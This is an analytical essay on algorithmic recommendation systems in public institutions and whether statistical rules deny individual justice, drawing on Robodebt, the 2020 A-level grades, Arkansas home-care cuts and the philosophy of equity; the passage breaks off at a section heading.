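# Algorithmic Justice and the Risk of "Technocratic Dictatorship" in Public Institutions Run with AI

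## What recommendation systems do in public offices

Courts, welfare offices, immigration authorities and other public bodies use recommendation systems to help decide who receives a benefit, whose claim an investigator checks and who waits for trial in jail. These systems are software that advises an official on a person's case by providing a score, a category or a draft decision. Many work by comparing the person with a large number of people from earlier cases. Public bodies adopt them mainly to save time, clear backlogs and catch fraud. Critics object that the comparison leaves out whatever makes a case unusual, that officials follow the recommendation anyway, and that unelected technical staff therefore make the real decision.

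### One claim, from form to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a cleaner named Ana loses her job and applies online for an emergency payment to cover her rent. The form asks for her date of birth, last employer, address and bank details. Her answers show that she opened her bank account nine days ago and has moved twice this month. She did both because she left a violent partner who controlled the couple's money, but the form has no box for that, and the software has only the form's data to work with.

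The department has fitted a statistical model to several hundred thousand old claims whose outcomes it knows. Officials found fraud in 30 of every 100 past cases where the claimant had a new account, two recent moves and no job, so the software gives Ana a score of 30%. The score is an aggregate, meaning it is based on a pattern across many people and not on her case alone. It may also be well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of all the people scored at 30% turn out to have committed fraud. But calibration describes the group, so the score can't show which 70 of every 100 people with Ana's profile are honest.

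The office refers everyone above 25%, so the official who opens Ana's file sees the recommendation "high risk: withhold payment and request documents". He has discretion, meaning he can lawfully choose between outcomes, so he can override the recommendation and pay her. If he phones Ana, he will hear about the partner. This is a case-specific factor, a fact about one person's situation that should change the decision but that the general rule or model leaves out. If he has forty more files to clear by five o'clock, he may just click "accept". Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking.

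Ana can appeal. A tribunal might read a letter from the shelter where she is staying and order the payment, some weeks after the rent was due. Her lawyer could argue from individual justice, which requires a decision to be based on an assessment of the person's own case. Or the lawyer could argue from equity, a legal idea going back to Aristotle, which means correcting a general rule where it gives the wrong result in a particular case.

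People in Britain who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million such advances in 2024–25. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool it uses, describes software that learns from the outcomes of past advances and estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The claimant can appeal.

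Unlike Ana's official, the DWP employee never sees the score and does not learn that the model made the referral. The department also mixes in requests from a random control group. The model selects whom to check but does not advise on the decision, so it is harder for staff to defer to it. The department reports that the model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection. The direct saving is modest. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* puts it at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 flagged requests that staff then rejected.

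### Rules, scores and drafts

Some office software only applies rules that a person has written out in full, such as reducing a payment by a set amount when monthly income exceeds a threshold. Such a program learns nothing from past cases, and a clerk with a calculator and enough time would reach the same answer. It can still do harm on a large scale if the rule is bad, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did by generating false debts. *Designing transparency for government AI* cites that failure, among others, as a reason to publish how such tools work.

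For a statistical risk score, such as Ana's or the DWP's, people choose what to predict and which data to use, and a computer calculates how much weight to give each item, so nobody writes the rule itself. The result depends on what the office counted as a correct answer in the past. In its fairness review, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee then refuses payment. The model's measured accuracy is therefore only as reliable as the employees' judgement.

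The newest tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can read a file written in ordinary prose and write a summary or a draft decision. This matters for the critique because a language model could in principle read the letter from Ana's shelter, though it could also leave the letter out of its summary. Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested such a tool on interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with the summaries spent 23 minutes less on a transcript than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Specialists checked every summary before an official saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. A sample of the decisions showed no difference in quality between the two groups, but the pilots were small and the Home Office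 asked for further evaluation.

Those pilots took place in 2024, and the tool went into live use in April 2026. An MP asked how the government would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers. In *Asylum*, the minister, Norris (2026), cited a duty to read all the evidence, routine quality checks and a planned feedback system, but did not mention having a specialist check each summary first, as in the pilots. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a campaigning briefing that calls for the tool's suspension, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers need not verify the output against the original transcript and that applicants can neither see nor correct the summary of their own interview. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript will catch an omission, but a duty to read all the evidence does not guarantee that busy caseworkers will do so.

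Elsewhere, language models already do more than summarize. In Nevada, unemployment claimants who appeal have a video hearing. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes a plan for software to compare the hearing transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then give a recommended decision to a referee, who verifies it. The state was rolling out the tool in March 2026 after disappointing accuracy had delayed it, according to *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Arab Times. In Ana's story, a person finally looks at the file afresh on appeal, but in Nevada the referee would receive a recommendation at that stage too.

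### Advice and automation

Lawyers usually sort these systems by whether a person takes part. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, distinguishes decisions that software makes alone from those it makes with a "human-in-the-loop". The DWP's advances model is hard to classify this way. The DWP says the model makes no automated decisions, yet the same record compares the waiting time for referred requests with that for requests "approved automatically". A person seems to make every refusal that follows from the model, while at least some approvals involve no one.

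A human signature on a decision is weak evidence that a person made it. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), the head of the US government's personnel office, tells agencies to ask what actually justified the decision. If officials ratify the software's output without reviewing the underlying record, that output is a principal basis for the decision, whoever formally approved it. Kupor also urges agencies to adopt AI faster, and holds that a proper independent review generally does make the decision the official's own. The guidance covers hiring, not benefits, but the idea also applies elsewhere. Several legal systems have a comparable test of meaningful human involvement, based on whether a person really made the decision or merely approved a machine's output.

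### How widely governments use them

No country publishes a precise count of recommendation systems. The closest substitute is the US inventory of federal AI, which lists 3,611 uses for 2025. Agencies designated 445 of them "high-impact". The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that runs the inventory, reserves that designation for AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The uses it presumes to be high-impact include benefit eligibility, fraud detection, asylum, bail and sentencing.

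The larger number overstates how much the government decides with AI because it includes plans, pilots and retired projects. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party reconstruction from OMB's file, lists only 1,040 uses marked as deployed and 56 categorized as benefits processing. Many entries do not concern individual cases. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which the agency attributed to a change in reporting. Even the high-impact group includes items such as a telephone voice bot for veterans.

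In other ways the count is too low. It omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so an American Robodebt would not appear in it. The high-impact test is also narrow. It covers AI that is the principal basis of a decision, whereas under President Biden the stricter safeguards applied to AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) identifies 32 uses that agencies downgraded after this change. For more than half of them, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis of a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told FedScoop that this is hard to judge when software informs a person, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the software is part of the decision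 process. This is a serious gap for recommendation systems, because their function is to inform a person.

Growth figures need the same care, because sources disagree and some of the rise comes from better reporting. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) says the number of use cases rose 105% in a year, while Brookings puts the increase at 69%. They agree on the total for 2025 but use different totals for 2024.

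Murray (2026), a minister's reply to Parliament titled *Government Departments*, concedes that Britain has no single mandatory mechanism for counting the AI tools in operation. A public register of algorithmic tools held 125 records at the last published count, and as of July 2025 the DWP had only one machine-learning model live at scale, the one for advances. Brazil's courts began AI projects earlier and more widely. Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025) cites a 2023 survey that found 140 AI projects in 62 of the country's 91 courts, 77 of them still at the planning or early development stage. Newer tools there write as well as sort, and *GaIA* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, describes one that drafts judgments for appeal judges in each judge's own style.

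### The charge in four claims

Here, "algorithmic justice" means justice administered by or with algorithms. Elsewhere it usually means fairness in how algorithms treat groups, and arguments often confuse the two. The DWP's fairness review concerns how its model treats groups. It found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff rejected referred requests from both at an equivalent rate. The model also referred some age groups more often even though fewer of those referrals were correct. The department promised to retrain the model, which may well fix those disparities. But a model with no disparities could still be wrong about Ana, because her trouble does not come from belonging to any group the department compares.

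The critique that concerns Ana runs through four claims:

1. Recommendations that rest on aggregates miss case-specific factors.
2. A decision that misses such a factor is unjust to the person, even if the system is accurate on average.
3. Officials follow the recommendation anyway, although they have the power to override it.
4. Power over the decision therefore passes from the official to the people who build the system.

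These claims are of different kinds, so someone can accept one and reject another. What a model leaves out is a technical matter, and a system that reads letters as well as forms might leave out less. Whether the omission wrongs Ana is a moral question, which can't be settled by measuring accuracy. The claim about officials concerns their behaviour, which an office can try to change, as the DWP does by hiding the score.

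The last step in the critics' argument needs more support than the first three. Someone set the threshold in Ana's office at 25%. At 35% she would have received her money, so that choice affected her more than anything the official did. If a contractor's engineer chose the threshold and no one else reviewed it, the critics have a case. If a minister chose it and has to defend it in parliament, power has moved from the official to an elected politician.

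*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI could also ease the conflict between expert agencies and democratic control, which it traces back to the American railroad commission of 1887. AI could do this by letting courts, Congress and the public query huge administrative records easily. This is a proposal rather than a result, and it depends on agencies documenting and auditing their systems. But Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the American inventory were missing some required risk information.

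"Technocratic dictatorship" is a polemical name for the supposed outcome of the four claims. Technocracy is an established concept, meaning government in which technical experts decide on the strength of their expertise. The full phrase seems to have no settled author or definition in writing about government software. CounterPunch's *Algorithmic Dictatorship* (2023), an opinion piece, extends the accusation from policing to global finance, and *Algorithmic Tyranny and Artificial Intelligence Totalitarianism in Digital Society* (Setiawan, Nashifa and Jawan, 2026) uses similar language in an academic journal. A more neutral term is algocracy, or rule by algorithm, in which software structures public decisions and limits human participation in them. *Algocracy in the Judiciary* applies the term to eight kinds of court tool and finds that trust suffers when systems are opaque, when judges delegate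 without control or when the data carry old biases. A court could correct these faults one at a time, whereas the charge of "dictatorship" alleges that the people subject to the system have no means of correcting it.

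## How an aggregate recommendation loses the facts of a case

The claim that aggregates miss case-specific factors is mostly a matter of arithmetic, so it is easier to check than the critics' claims about justice or power. Ana's emergency payment shows how those factors are lost. Systems in Australia, England and Arkansas show how this can affect people on a large scale.

### From a person to a row of data

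Before the software can compare Ana with anyone, the office has to turn her into a list of recorded features, which statisticians write as x. Hers reads: no job, a bank account nine days old, two moves this month. The model works out what happened with past claimants who had the same x and returns the average. Let y be 1 for a fraudulent claim and 0 for an honest one. The score is then

s(x) = P(y = 1 | x)

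or, in words, the share of claims that turn out to be fraudulent among people whose recorded features are x.

Now let z be a fact that nobody recorded, in this case that Ana was escaping a violent partner. The formula does not include z, so a woman who fled and a man running a scam get the same score if their forms match.

A fact can be lost in several ways. The form may not ask about it, or may offer only answers that don't fit. An analyst may leave out a column because it is blank in most of the old files. A clerk may type the fact into a notes field that the model does not read. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi complain in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that databases hold "the brute facts of what we do without the reasons". Ana's file, for example, records two moves but not why she moved. Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century pioneer of statistics whom they quote, thought losing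 such detail was an advantage, because the more people he observed, the more their peculiarities faded and the general facts stood out. Someone forecasting next year's fraud losses would probably agree with him.

### Fifty people in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 claimants have the same recorded features as Ana, and 300 of them commit fraud. The model gives all of them a score of 30%. Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 were escaping a violent partner, and that none of those 50 commits fraud. All 300 fraudulent claims then come from the other 950 people, whose true rate is 300/950, or 31.6%. The score is a weighted average of the two rates:

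30% = (0.05 × 0%) + (0.95 × 31.6%)

This score is perfectly calibrated, so an auditor with only the same columns of data will find nothing wrong. But the score is 30 percentage points too high for each of the 50 and 1.6 points too low for everyone else.

The unrecorded fact does have a small effect, because the 50 honest claimants lower the group's score from 31.6% to 30%. But all 1,000 people get the same reduction, so Ana's circumstances lower her score no more than they lower a fraudster's.

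The usual measures of accuracy barely reflect the problem. One of them, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the prediction and what happened, so lower is better. Giving everyone 30% produces a score of 0.210. If the office recorded z and gave 0% to the 50 and 31.6% to the rest, the score would be 0.205, an improvement of about 2%. A department that adds questions to its form only when they raise average accuracy might reasonably decide that this one isn't worth adding. But the question would move the 50 from above the office's 25% threshold to 0%.

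Recording the fact can also make things worse for other people. If the threshold were 31%, the office would refer nobody in this group without z in the data, but adding z would lead it to refer the other 950 people, 650 of whom are honest.

### More files, same columns

A bigger dataset would make the estimated average more precise, but it would not separate Ana from the rest of her group. With 1,000 past claims in the group, the standard error of the estimate, a measure of how far chance alone is likely to push it off, is about 1.4 percentage points. With 100,000 past claims, it is about 0.14 points. But the figure being estimated is still 30%, and one person in twenty in the enlarged group is still in Ana's position. To tell her case apart, the office needs to record another variable for each claim.

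A more sophisticated algorithm has the same limit if it works from the same x. It may find a pattern in the recorded data that partly indicates z. For example, people who flee a partner may often close a joint account first. The score would then fall for many of the 50, but it would also fall for a fraudster who closed a joint account, and it would not fall for Ana if she never had one.

Some wrong predictions are not caused by a missing fact. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, notes that some events may be unpredictable even with complete information, such as a crime someone commits on the spur of the moment. A model can also be wrong because the people it scores now differ from the people in its training data. The chapter puts the accuracy of a typical deployed model, measured by AUC, at between 0.7 and 0.8.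 An AUC in that range means the model ranks a randomly chosen person who will have the predicted outcome as riskier than one who won't 70% to 80% of the time. So critics can't prove their point with a wrong score alone. They have to show that someone could have known a particular fact at the time and that it would have changed the decision.

### The reference-class problem

If Ana's office adds a column for people staying in a shelter, she joins a smaller group with a lower fraud rate. It could also add columns for her work history, her references and her children, but it would have to decide where to stop.

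Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. John Venn described it in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach named it in the twentieth century. A person belongs to many groups, each group has its own frequency, and the frequencies alone don't determine which one applies to the person. Suppose the office finds fraud in 30% of claims from people with a new account, two recent moves and no job, in 6% of claims from cleaners who have just lost work, and in 1% of claims from people in shelters. Ana belongs to all three groups, and all three figures can be correct.

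Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but its two requirements conflict, because a narrower group has fewer people in it. Ten yes-or-no questions divide claimants into 1,024 groups. If the office has 300,000 old claims, each group has about 290 on average, enough for a rough estimate. Twenty questions make more than a million groups, so most would be empty. With enough questions, Ana would be the only person in her group, and there would be no past claims from which to calculate a frequency for her present one.

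Models used in practice handle the empty groups by using data from other claimants. They estimate how much a new bank account raises the risk among claimants in general, then apply that estimate to Ana. This works if a new account means much the same thing for everyone. But it means something different for a woman who opened one to get her money away from her partner, and a model trained on few such cases can't detect the difference. The estimates are therefore least reliable for unusual combinations of facts, where the office most needs help.

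The textbook chapter illustrates the same limit with car insurance. An insurer charges a skilled driver more because he drives a red sports car, and owners of such cars have more accidents. His price may fall if he fits a device that records how he drives, but the insurer still can't judge him on his own merits alone, because it can only interpret his data by comparing them with data from other drivers. It can allow for a badly designed junction near his home only if enough of its past customers lived near it too.

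This weakens the critics' complaint if "treat me as an individual" means "do not compare me with anyone", because no official can do that either. An official who phones Ana and believes her is relying on a generalization about people who tell such stories. A stronger complaint is that the office ignored a relevant fact it could easily have obtained. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whose work the chapter draws on, argues that decision-makers may rely on limited information when getting more would take more effort than it is worth. The chapter replies that automated systems often stop people from volunteering information that they could easily supply. Ana's shelter has already written the letter. The office would need a way to upload it and someone to read it, or perhaps a language model that could use it without a new column.

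### Averaging over time: Robodebt

The systems in Australia, England and Arkansas used formulas that people wrote in advance, rather than learning from past cases as Ana's did. The formulas still worked with aggregates or broad categories, and the loss of a case's facts is easier to see in them than in a machine-learning model.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, averaged a person's income over time. Australian law based the main working-age benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so that help arrived when money was short. Claimants declared their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held the total that an employer had reported, often for the whole year. Murphy (2021), the Federal Court judge who approved the first settlement with Robodebt's victims, explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that the software spread this total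 evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the averaged figure was higher and the person didn't explain why, the department raised a debt.

Suppose a single warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. He then loses his job, earns nothing from January to June, and claims unemployment benefit, truthfully declaring no income. Dividing his annual total of A$26,000 by 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each one, including those in which he earned nothing.

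According to Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments*, the benefit in early 2016 was A$527.60 a fortnight for a single person without children. The first A$102 of fortnightly income did not reduce the payment. Each dollar between A$102 and A$252 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$252 reduced it by 60 cents. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 therefore reduced the benefit by A$523.80, leaving A$3.80.

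| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | None | A$527.60 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$3.80 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$6,809.40, leaving aside supplements and the credits that sometimes reduced the effect of the income test. The scheme could add a 10% penalty. The tax office's total is accurate and the division is correct, but the calculation loses the timing of the income. The total is A$26,000 whether a man earned it steadily all year or earned it all by Christmas.

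Few claimants had the steady earnings that would have made averaging largely harmless. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data on benefit recipients from 2010 to 2019 for the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme. He reports on the blog Austaxpolicy that, among recipients with earnings, income was stable over the year for under 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and at most 10% of parents. Of the rest, more than 80% had periods when their income differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight. Whiteford also quotes Deanna Amato, whose court case in 2019 led the government to admit that the method was unlawful. Much like the warehouse worker, she had worked full-time for half the year and then claimed a student payment.

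The same official guide describes a family supplement whose income test uses the whole financial year, so the annual total is the right figure for that test. An annual total loses a necessary fact only when the law requires income for a particular fortnight.

The department relied on people to supply the missing fact by sending in their payslips. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post that reprints the overview of the inquiry's report, explains why so many did not. The reviews went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Department staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Many letters went to old addresses. In the pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the designers could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017 averaging had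 produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the scheme treated many people as having had income when they had none, then demanded that they repay support they had needed. Murphy puts the unlawful demands at A$1.763 billion or more, made against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them repaid a total of about A$751 million. Some had probably been overpaid, but the department had no proper evidence of who they were or how much they had been overpaid.

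The government refunded the money and cancelled the outstanding debts. An initial class action settlement added about A$112 million. Lawyers appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, including officials' attempts to mislead earlier investigations. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, the largest class action settlement in Australian history according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered claims, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. Standard payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments to people who chose an individual assessment are expected to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class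 action settlement*.

### Averaging over a school: A-levels in 2020

A-levels are the exams that decide most university places in England. Ministers cancelled them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to produce grades without them. It asked schools to estimate the grade each student would have achieved in each subject and to rank the students from strongest to weakest.

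For all but small classes, Ofqual's model ignored the teacher's grade and used only the order. It began with the grades that the school's students had achieved in that subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted them if this year's class had better or worse results in earlier exams than its predecessors. If earlier results were available for every student, the formula for the share of the class that would receive grade k was

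share of grade k = C + q − p

where C is the school's past share of that grade, q is the share that the earlier exam results predict for this year's class, and p is the share that the same method predicts for past classes. The model handed out the resulting grades from the top of the list to the bottom, with some further adjustment to keep national results in line with other years.

Suppose a chemistry class of 20 includes the best chemist the school has ever taught, but nobody at the school has received an A*, the highest grade, in three years. Suppose also that 40% of students nationally with her earlier results go on to get an A*. She raises the class's predicted share of A*s by at most two percentage points (40% of one twentieth), but one A* requires five. The model's only information about her work in chemistry is that she ranks first in the class, so if her classmates resemble their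 predecessors, it will probably give her whatever grade the school's top student usually gets.

Ofqual released the results on 13 August 2020. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised around 2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but about 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. Students protested, and four days later the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades. Each student received the teacher's grade, or the calculated one if it was higher.

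The 39.1% is the share of grades the model lowered, though it is sometimes mistaken for the model's error rate. Teachers had been generous. After the withdrawal, about 38% of A-level grades in England were an A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019. Many of the lowered grades were therefore probably closer to what an exam would have produced, but without an exam nobody could say which ones. The model did quite well at what Ofqual had asked of it, keeping the national distribution of grades close to that of earlier years, but the chemist could not tell from that whether her own grade was right.

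The reference-class problem also affected the model. A school that enters three students for Latin has too few past results to average, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades for classes of about five or fewer and a blend of the teachers' and the model's grades for slightly larger ones. The teachers' grades were higher than the model's, so students in small classes, which are more common in private schools, tended to do better.

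### Fixed categories: home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person and used professional judgement to recommend a number of hours of help. The state then brought in an algorithm. A nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but the software used about 60 of the answers to sort the person into one of about two dozen groups, each with a set number of hours.

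Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the new system cut care for Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a handful of items meant dozens fewer hours a month. People's needs vary gradually, but the hours dropped in steps, so two people with almost the same needs could fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

The textbook chapter cites an example from Lecher's article in which an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The answer was literally true, but on the questionnaire it made a serious disability look like a sign of good health. A nurse deciding on the hours of care would have seen at once why the amputation mattered.

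The state had a reasonable motive. It said that nurses' decisions had been too subjective, and two people with the same needs should not get different hours because different nurses visited them. Fixed categories remove that inconsistency because the same answers always produce the same hours. But people who differ in ways the questions don't cover also get the same hours.

Legal Aid of Arkansas took the state to court. The litigation revealed that a software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not properly account for diabetes. A separate error in the coding of cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued. In May 2018 a state judge struck down the rule behind the system because the department had not properly told the public about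 the algorithm before adopting it. The state later replaced the algorithm.

### Bugs, unlawful rules and lost facts

Many of the faults in these systems had causes other than aggregation. One way to sort the faults is to ask who would still get the wrong result if the code were correct and the rule lawful.

According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, Robodebt's software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Better programmers could have fixed these bugs, but the repaired software would still have divided A$26,000 by 26 and sent the warehouse worker the same debt.

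Averaging also broke the law. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that it might not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues at another department while they were preparing that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. No statistical method causes or cures such dishonesty. Parliament could in theory have made averaging lawful, though the Royal Commission notes that this would have meant rewriting people's entitlements for past years. The worker's debt would then have been valid, even though he had nothing to live on from January to June.

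The illegality and the lost information are nevertheless closely connected. The Federal Court's declaration in Murphy's judgment covers debts for which the department relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate. It does not ban averaging outright. The average could be used as evidence if there was reason to think it fitted the person, and the department broke the law by not finding out whether it did.

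The chemistry student's grade came from a model that worked as Ofqual had designed it, and the government dropped the model before any court could rule on whether it was lawful. Her case is the purest example of loss through averaging because the calculation used no evidence about her own chemistry beyond her rank.

In Arkansas, the errors over diabetes and cerebral palsy were bugs. The failure to tell the public was a legal fault, which the state could have corrected by starting again with proper notice. With both corrected, the system would still have recorded the amputee as having "no foot problems". The state could fix that too by adding an answer for people who have lost a foot. But someone has to notice each such gap first, usually because the system has already given somebody the wrong result.

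A lost fact also does much less damage if someone looks for it before the office acts. Australia had matched benefit records against tax data for years before Robodebt, and officials could learn no more from a mismatch then than they could later. Each year, staff selected about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, checked them and contacted the people concerned. If that didn't settle a case, they asked the employer for exact pay dates. They sometimes used an average, often after the person had agreed that it matched their actual earnings. Robodebt's designers planned 866,857 reviews covering three years of payments, and the savings they promised depended on skipping most of those checks.

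## Whether it is unjust to decide a case by a statistical rule

A system that loses facts may still be the best way to handle a million claims, so proving that anyone has suffered an injustice takes a moral argument, not just the arithmetic of averages. The oldest part of that argument comes from Aristotle, who was writing about laws rather than statistics. The newer parts come mostly from philosophers and lawyers, many of them worried about risk scores in criminal courts. Their objections differ, and a change that answers one may not answer another.

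### Aristotle's correction of general rules

Aristotle begins *Of equity*, a short chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, with a puzzle. People praise both what is just and what is equitable, yet an equitable decision often departs from the law. If justice and equity differ, it seems that one of them can't be good.

Aristotle answers that equity is a kind of justice, and better than the legal kind. Lawmakers have to speak in general terms, but on some matters no general statement is always right, so they lay down what holds in most cases, knowing that it will fail in some. Aristotle blames neither the law nor the lawmaker for this, because human affairs vary too much for any rule to fit them all. The right course is to decide an exception as the lawmaker would have if he had foreseen it. Another translation, *Justice*, calls equity "a correction of law where it is defective owing to its universality".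 Aristotle compares it to the lead ruler that masons used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of each stone.

Suppose a benefits office stops four weeks of payments to anyone who misses an appointment without calling. Martin, an unemployed roofer, has a stroke on the morning of his appointment and spends the day in intensive care. If the rule is applied literally, he loses the money. Aristotle's test is easy to apply here, because the lawmaker, if asked about such a case, would almost certainly not have wanted to penalize him.

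The test is harder to apply to a score than to a rule against missing appointments, because the rule has a purpose an official can ask about, while a figure of 80% is only an estimate. But somebody in the office decided to act on every case above a certain threshold. That threshold is the general rule that needs correcting, and an official can ask whether the person who chose it would have wanted it applied to Martin.

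It is less clear that Aristotle wanted judges to correct the law when it goes wrong. The legal philosopher John Gardner, among others, reads him as saying that judges may depart from the law to do justice. Beever (2004), in *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice*, points to passages that fit this reading badly. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that a judge goes by the law and an arbitrator by the equity of the case. In the *Politics*, he warns against changing laws lightly and thinks it better to tolerate some errors. If Beever is right, Aristotle shows that general rules will sometimes go wrong, but not that the official deciding a case should correct them, so an office could follow Aristotle and still give that job to someone else.

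### What Martin could complain about

Individual justice is a broader demand than equity. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022), Binns takes it to rule out comparing a case with earlier ones or generalizing from them, and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. Aristotle kept the general rule and corrected it where it failed, whereas individual justice in this sense puts the use of any general rule in doubt. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case. Binns's earlier paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), traces a similar idea to an American Supreme Court case of 2000, which refers to "respect based on the unique personality each of us possesses".

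If Martin said that the office had failed to treat him as an individual, he could mean several things.

Martin could mean that nobody took account of the stroke. That complaint is resolved if his daughter sends in a letter from the hospital and the official restores the money after reading it.

Martin could mean that the office judged him by what other people did. Suppose the software estimates whether each person who missed an appointment had a good reason. Of every 100 past claimants with Martin's record who missed an appointment without calling, 80 had no good reason, so the software recommends stopping his money. If Martin had not had a stroke and had simply stayed in bed, the recommendation would be correct, and an official who looked into his case would find no excuse. But he could still object that the office did not know he had stayed in bed, and only assumed it because 80 out of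 100 other people had no good reason.

Or he could mean that nobody accountable for the decision gave him reasons. Suppose the office correctly bases its decision on proof that he stayed in bed. His letter says only that his payment has stopped, and the person who answers the phone can't tell him why. The office has missed no relevant fact and has not relied on other people's behaviour, so this complaint does not depend on either of the others.

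### Punished for other people's conduct

Philosophers of criminal law have most closely studied the objection that a statistical rule judges a person by other people's conduct. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, sets aside biased data and biased error rates, because those are mostly faults in how people use the tools, and asks whether a tool that works properly would still wrong the defendant. A risk score measures how often people who share the defendant's recorded features were arrested again, so a court that detains him because of his score is acting on those people's behaviour.

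One of her examples is Charles Shonubi, whom an American court convicted of smuggling heroin into the country on eight trips, though officers had caught him with drugs on only one. To set the sentence, the trial court multiplied the amount from that trip by eight. He appealed, and the case went back for resentencing. Prosecutors then estimated the total using the amounts seized from other smugglers who had used the same method and been caught at the same airport. Judge Newman sent the case back again, because the analyses concerned "drug trafficking generally and not … Shonubi specifically". Newman objected to using other smugglers' loads to decide how much Shonubi had carried, although there was no doubt that he was a smuggler.

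In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) uses the example of a concert where you buy a ticket but 99% of the audience sneak in without one. If a court fines you because anyone in the audience is 99% likely to have sneaked in, your decision to pay made no difference to how you were treated, and you have less reason to buy a ticket next time. Geddes thinks predictive software is making courts less interested in a defendant's intentions and motives, and more interested in the features he shares with past offenders. She does not recommend a ban, and says the net benefit of such tools is hard to judge even within criminal law.

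Jorgensen does not want to ban statistics either. She rejects the idea that the right to be treated as an individual is a right to a personalized decision, since a model with enough variables can personalize a criminal sentence very finely. On her account, the state must be able to justify its procedures to each person subject to them, and can't do so by pointing to good results on average. She therefore sets conditions for using any fact as a predictor in criminal law. People must be able to control the fact and to find out that the authorities use it. Where using it imposes unavoidable extra burdens, the people who bear them must get benefits that outweigh them.

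Martin's record of missed appointments might meet these conditions if the office had told claimants that it counted. His postcode would not, because few people on benefits can choose where they live, and neither would the stroke. Jorgensen designed the conditions for criminal law. A benefits office does not convict anyone, but stopping a man's money because he missed an appointment is enough like a punishment for the comparison to be fair. The conditions matter less if the office uses the same score to decide whom to phone with a reminder, because a reminder places little burden on anyone.

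### Schauer's defence of generalization

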